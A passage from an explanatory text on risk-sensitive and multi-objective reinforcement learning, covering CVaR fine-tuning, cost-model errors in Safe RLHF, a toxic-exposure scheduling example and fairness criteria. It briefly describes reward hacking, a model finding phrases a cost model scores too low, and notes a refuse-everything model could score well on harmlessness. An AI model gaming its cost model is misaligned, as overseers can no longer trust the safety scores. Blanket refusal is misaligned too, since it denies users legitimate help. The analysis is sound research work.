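Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, address the other source of spread, the variation among answers to the same prompt. They sample several answers to each prompt, compute the CVaR of the scores for that prompt, and average over prompts. This targets the worst answers to each prompt, but the averaging again lets very good results on one prompt offset bad results on another.

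Their model takes the share of worst answers, α, as an input, so an operator can make it more or less cautious without retraining. They compared it with models trained for one fixed α by Chaudhary and colleagues' method. On the film reviews, the score is the estimated probability that the continuation is positive:

| Model | Average of the worst 20% | Average of the worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for the worst 10% | 0.66 | 0.79 |
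| Trained for the worst 90% | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable, set to match each column | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Training for the worst 10% of answers more than doubled the tail score and lowered the broader average by about 0.1. The size of that drop is uncertain because the standard deviations across five repetitions were around 0.2 to 0.25. On a separate safety task, the model trained for the worst 10% did better on both measures. But the score there measured only harmlessness, so a model that refused everything might also have done well.

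The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model by current standards, and trained on α no lower than 0.1. A handful of samples per prompt will rarely include an answer that occurs once in 1,000 draws. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) addresses this with a method that learns to sample low-scoring answers more often, similar to the importance sampling in the satellite case, so that the model gets more training on its rare failures.

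### When the cost model is wrong

Every method that uses a cost model depends on its scores, and training on the tail may amplify the model's errors. Random errors largely cancel in an average over many answers. They don't cancel among the answers with the highest estimated costs, because overestimating an answer's cost makes it more likely to be in that group. This happens even if errors are no larger in the tail than elsewhere, and larger errors there make the problem worse.

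Dai and colleagues' combined cost model classified about 86% of answers correctly as safe or unsafe. Suppose it is equally accurate on both kinds of answer, and apply it to 1,000 answers before and after Safe RLHF:

| | Harmful answers | Harmful answers flagged | Safe answers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 531 | 456 | 66 | 87% |
| After training | 25 | 21 | 137 | 13% |

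The better the training works, the more of the answers that are rated most harmful are false alarms. A method that keeps penalizing those answers will mostly teach the model to avoid harmless ones, which makes it less helpful. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) limits average harm for a related reason. It argues that enforcing safety for every answer would make training brittle because the largest violation would dominate.

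Limits on average harm also reward a model for making safe answers look even safer, which it can do by finding phrases that the cost model scores far too low. RePO removes that incentive once the score falls below 0, but it also doesn't penalise a harmful answer that the cost model wrongly scores below 0.

Independent evaluations give some idea of how much of the improvement is real. RePO's lead over Safe RLHF was larger when measured by GPT-4 than by the cost model, so it is unlikely to come only from exploiting the cost model's errors. The evidence for RAD with CVaR weights is weaker. RAD's lead of four percentage points was measured by the cost model used in training, and on HarmBench the difference between its wins and losses was too small to distinguish from the variation between repetitions.

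Human ratings can correct some of these errors. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) calibrates automatic scores so that the CVaR of human ratings stays at a chosen level. Generating answers that met the target took less computation when the automatic scores agreed more closely with the human ratings. Liu and colleagues suggest having people score several answers to each prompt and averaging the worst scores. This method is practical for the worst 10% of answers, but not for much rarer failures.

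## Toxic exposure: when an average is right and when a return hides harm

A return adds up all the steps of a run, but some harm depends on a single step. Mertens and colleagues illustrate this with a small company whose three employees work with toxic substances. Each day for 30 days, the employer gives each employee one of three tasks. The day's dose depends on the employee's skill S and the task's toxicity T:

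dose = max(0, (1 − S) × T + noise)

Without the noise, the daily doses are:

| | Task 1 (toxicity 70) | Task 2 (toxicity 25) | Task 3 (toxicity 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 (skill 0.75) | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Employee 2 (skill 0.6) | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Employee 3 (skill 0.2) | 56 | 20 | 8 |

One high dose can cause immediate damage, moderate doses can add up over a month, and small doses over many months can cause chronic illness. Mertens and colleagues set thresholds of 25 for a day and 400 for a month:

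daily utility = Σ 1 / (1 + e^(0.5(d − 25)))

monthly utility = Σ 1 / (1 + e^(0.02(D − 400)))

d is an employee's dose for the day, D is their total for the month, and both sums run over the three employees. Each term is close to 1 for a low dose, 0.5 at the threshold and close to 0 well above it.

ESR applies the monthly function to each month's totals, while SER applies it to the average monthly totals. A third criterion, returns of scalarised rewards (RSR), applies the daily function at each step and adds up the results. A combined criterion multiplies the three scores to imitate a logical "and".

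### What the programs learned

Mertens and colleagues trained a program for each criterion, using a different algorithm each time:

| Criterion | Learned schedule |
|---|---|
| RSR (each day) | Mostly keeps employees on the task that matches their skill |
| ESR (each month) | Switches tasks so that all three totals stay near 400, with some days above 25 |
| SER (average month) | Rotates employees 1 and 2 to protect them, and "sacrifices" employee 3 |
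| Combined | Gives employee 3 the most toxic task even more often than under SER |

Mertens and colleagues conclude that the company needs more staff or better protection, not that it should sacrifice anyone. We can check by hand that no schedule keeps all three employees within the monthly limit of 400. Dividing each dose by that employee's 1 − S gives the task's toxicity, so these quotients add up to 105 a day, or 3,150 a month, under any schedule. If all three employees received exactly 400, the quotients would add up to only 1,600 + 1,000 + 500 = 3,100, so at least one employee must exceed 400. The monthly limit also conflicts with the daily limit of 25. Only employee 1 can do task 1 without exceeding 25 in a day, but doing it on more than 21 days takes employee 1 above 400 for the month.

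The formulas also let us score some simple schedules, again without noise:

| Schedule | Monthly doses | Average daily utility | Monthly utility | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each employee on the task that matches their skill | 525, 300, 240 | 2.98 | 1.92 | 10.9 |
| A rotation with nearly equal doses | 405, 408, 408 | 2.73 | 1.40 | 5.3 |
| Employee 3 always on task 1, employee 1 on task 2 | 188, 120, 1,680 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 7.9 |

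Without noise every month is the same, so SER and ESR give the same monthly utility, and sacrificing employee 3 scores higher than the rotation under both. The ESR algorithm therefore seems to have returned a schedule much worse than the best one. The search for a combined policy probably did too, since matching tasks to skill scores higher than sacrificing employee 3. Noise changes these scores but not their order. Mertens and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept, and the differences between their learned schedules come at least as much from the algorithms as from the timescales.

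The sacrifice comes from the utility function. An employee with a dose of 500 contributes only 0.12 to the monthly score, so raising that dose to 1,680 barely lowers the score. Multiplying the scores for different timescales doesn't help, because each score still adds up the three employees' contributions. If the employer used the lowest of the three employees' monthly scores instead, the rotation would win with 0.46, against 0.08 and 0 for the other two schedules. The expected value vector, (−188, −120, −1,680), clearly shows which employee is harmed.

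### The case for averages

Averages are the right basis for many decisions. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a company that processes many videos every day and wants to keep power use and delays low. One slow job hardly matters, and the averages predict the company's monthly bill very well.

Averages can also be much easier to optimise. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, study policies that serve several users, with the geometric mean of the users' returns as the utility. Under SER, an algorithm can efficiently find the best randomised policy. Under ESR, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best policy unless P = NP, even in a deterministic environment. SER is easier because a lottery can split an indivisible item on average, while in any single run one user gets the whole item. SER is harder to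 optimise if the owner insists on a fixed, deterministic policy, as the Space Traders case showed.

In *Fair Prophets*, Dütting, Feldman and Molina (2026) find a similar gap when an allocator must divide a budget among n people whose needs become known one by one. They compare the allocator's result with the best that a planner who knew all the needs in advance could achieve. For utility functions that depend mostly on the worst-off person, the allocator can guarantee half of the planner's result when the utility applies to averages, but only 1/n of it when the utility applies to each run. The guarantee for averages also falls to 1/n if the allocator has only samples, however many, and doesn't know the probabilities.

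### When runs don't offset each other

SER suits a policy that runs many times, but the number of runs needed depends on how rare the disaster is. For the risky policy from the first section, the average harm over n runs has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 31.6/√n. Reducing that standard deviation to 0.1 takes about 100,000 runs, which will include about 100 disasters. The average is therefore a good guide only for someone who can survive 100 disasters. If a single disaster ends the series, most series won't reach even 1,000 runs.

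The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* lists appeals to the long run as one of two main kinds of argument for maximising expected utility, alongside arguments from axioms. The economist Paul Samuelson warned against a popular version of this reasoning in *Risk and Uncertainty*. He offered colleagues a coin-toss bet in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One refused but said he would accept 100 such bets, because the law of averages would then make a gain almost certain.

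The chance of losing money over 100 bets is only about 0.04%, but the largest possible loss rises from $100 to $10,000. Samuelson proved that if someone maximises expected utility and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to, they should also refuse the series. Repeating the bet adds the risks together, raising the standard deviation of the total from $150 to $1,500. Splitting the original bet into 100 bets of $2 against $1 reduces the risk, because the average gain stays at $50 while the standard deviation falls from $150 to $15. Similarly, a risky policy becomes safer when the same total exposure is spread over many small independent runs, but not when it is simply run more often.

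Averages can also mislead when the gains and losses go to different people. In *AETDICE*, Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated taxi to serve two groups of passengers. Under SER, the taxi served only one group in each run, chosen at random, so service was balanced only on average. Under ESR, it served both groups in every run. The SER policy might be acceptable to people who need a taxi every day, but good service tomorrow doesn't help someone who needs to get to hospital today.

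### Fairness per run and across runs

Researchers who study fair allocation draw the same distinction. Dütting and colleagues call an outcome fair ex ante if it is balanced on average across repeated runs, and fair ex post if it is balanced in each run. Fan and colleagues prefer the ex post standard because a policy can be fair on average while being unfair in every run. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue instead that guaranteeing fair treatment requires applying the utility function to the expected returns.

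An example with two people shows that each side has a point. Take the lower of the two people's returns as the utility:

| Policy | SER: lower of the two averages | ESR: average of the lower return |
|---|---|---|
| Always (3, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 1) or (1, 3), equally often | 2 | 1 |
| Always (2, 2) | 2 | 2 |

ESR can't distinguish a policy that always favours the first person from one that takes turns. SER can't distinguish taking turns from treating both people equally every time. Someone who cares about unfairness both on each occasion and on average needs both criteria.

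Judging fairness after the event can even hide a rare outcome that shows up in the averages. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (Igarashi and Oh, 2026) describes two fishers, Tina, who wants tuna, and Sam, who wants salmon. They divide three fishing grounds. Two of the grounds yield 5 tons of each fish. The third has a 1% chance of 1,000 tons of tuna and, independently, a 1% chance of 1,000 tons of salmon.

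If Tina gets both known grounds and Sam gets the third, each expects 10 tons, but the chance that neither will envy the other afterwards is only 0.99%. If each gets one known ground and Sam also gets the third, that chance is 99%, but Sam expects 15 tons and Tina only 5. The probability of no envy doesn't depend on how large the envy is, so the possible 1,000 tons barely affects it, although the expected values include that amount.

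### What a monthly total hides

Averaging over runs isn't the only way to lose a rare outcome. Consider two schedules for employee 3, without noise:

| Schedule | Monthly total | Highest daily dose | Days above 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 days on task 2, 22 on task 3 | 8 × 20 + 22 × 8 = 336 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 days on task 1, 28 on task 3 | 2 × 56 + 28 × 8 = 336 | 56 | 2 |

Both totals are below 400, but the second schedule has two days with more than twice the daily limit. The employer can divide the other tasks so that the other two employees' monthly totals also match. The two schedules then have identical return distributions. SER, ESR, stochastic dominance and CVaR use only the returns, so they give the same result for both schedules, and the peak daily exposure can't be recovered even from a perfectly learned joint distribution.

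RSR can distinguish the two schedules, but only weakly. Employee 3's average daily utility is 0.98 under the first and 0.93 under the second, because 28 safe days dilute the two dangerous ones. A planner using RSR alone would also accept the schedule that matches tasks to skill, under which employee 1 never exceeds the daily limit on average but has a total exposure of 525 in a month.

### Optimising at several timescales

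Mertens and colleagues therefore propose optimising for several timescales at once, which they suspect many real problems require. A company may care about its average time to serve a customer, but a few very long waits can ruin its reputation. In radiotherapy, doctors spread the dose over several sessions to protect healthy organs, but the total must be high enough to kill the tumour. Toxicologists also use a timescale of up to 90 days, which would mean adding up the doses from three monthly runs.

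This approach requires a utility function for each timescale and a rule for combining them. Mertens and colleagues expect a program will also have to learn the distributions of both the step-by-step rewards and the returns. Even then, finding a good policy is difficult because changing one day's assignment affects the scores at every timescale.

Kim and colleagues offer part of a solution. Their objective has the form

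G(E[F(R)])

where R is the return vector of a run. F applies one or more utility functions to each run, and G combines their averages. If F leaves the returns unchanged, this is SER. If G only adds, it's ESR. With both functions non-linear, the taxi's behaviour fell between the two, with some balanced runs and some that served a single group. In a maze with three goals, the SER policy had higher average returns but a much wider spread than the ESR policy, and the mixed objective again gave results in between.

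This doesn't cover single days, because F depends only on the return of the whole run. Kim and colleagues also require G to be concave, so each further gain is worth no more than the one before. The monthly utility for toxic exposure isn't concave above 400, where the harm levels off, so their method would need a different function to optimise across months.

### Recording the peak as an objective

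A simpler option is to add the peak to the reward vector. If m is the employee's highest dose so far this month, starting at 0, the extra reward for a day with dose d is

−max(0, d − m)

These rewards add up to minus the month's highest dose. The two schedules for employee 3 now return (−336, −20) and (−336, −56), so even their expected value vectors differ. The agent needs no extra memory if it already tracks accrued reward as in the Fishwood case, because the accrued reward for the new objective is −m. The employer could also add an objective that counts the days above 25 or sums the daily utilities. Existing ESR methods can then account for daily and monthly harm together.

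Kim and colleagues tested something similar with a simulated two-legged robot. When they rewarded it for covering a lot of ground with little effort, it learned a crouching walk and fell in 21.3% of runs. When they added an objective for keeping its body upright, with a penalty in the utility function for low totals, it fell in 1.7% of runs.

The drawback is that someone has to know which details of a run matter. The highest dose is the same whether two bad days came one after the other or three weeks apart. If the spacing affects recovery, the employer needs another objective, such as the highest two-day total. Each added objective also makes the return distribution harder to learn.

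### Risk first or preferences first

Multi-objective optimisation has a parallel debate about whether to summarise uncertainty before or after applying the utility function. *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (Tu, Kantas and colleagues, 2024) calls the two approaches "robustify then scalarise" and "scalarise then robustify". The first summarises the uncertain outcomes with a risk measure, such as the average, the worst case or CVaR, and then applies the utility function. The second applies the utility function to every outcome and then the risk measure. When the risk measure is the average, these are SER and ESR respectively.

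Tu and colleagues recommend choosing between the two approaches the same way one chooses between SER and ESR. They add that the first is easier to explain, because it looks like an ordinary multi-objective problem with cautious figures in place of the usual ones. The second requires a utility function before anyone can say which design is robust.

For linear utilities, averaging each objective before combining them gives the same result as averaging afterward, but the order can matter with other risk measures. In the clinic example from the linked rewards case, the worst case is 0 for both power and water, whether the clinic uses one generator or two separate systems. Taking the worst case of each objective first therefore makes the two options look equally bad. If the clinic instead adds power and water for each day and then takes the worst day, the generator scores 0 and the separate systems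 score 1. For the separate systems, the first calculation combines two failures that never happen on the same day.

The order of combining objectives and outcomes doesn't matter for someone who judges each outcome by its lowest objective and each option by its worst outcome. The lowest number in a table is the same whether one searches by rows or by columns.
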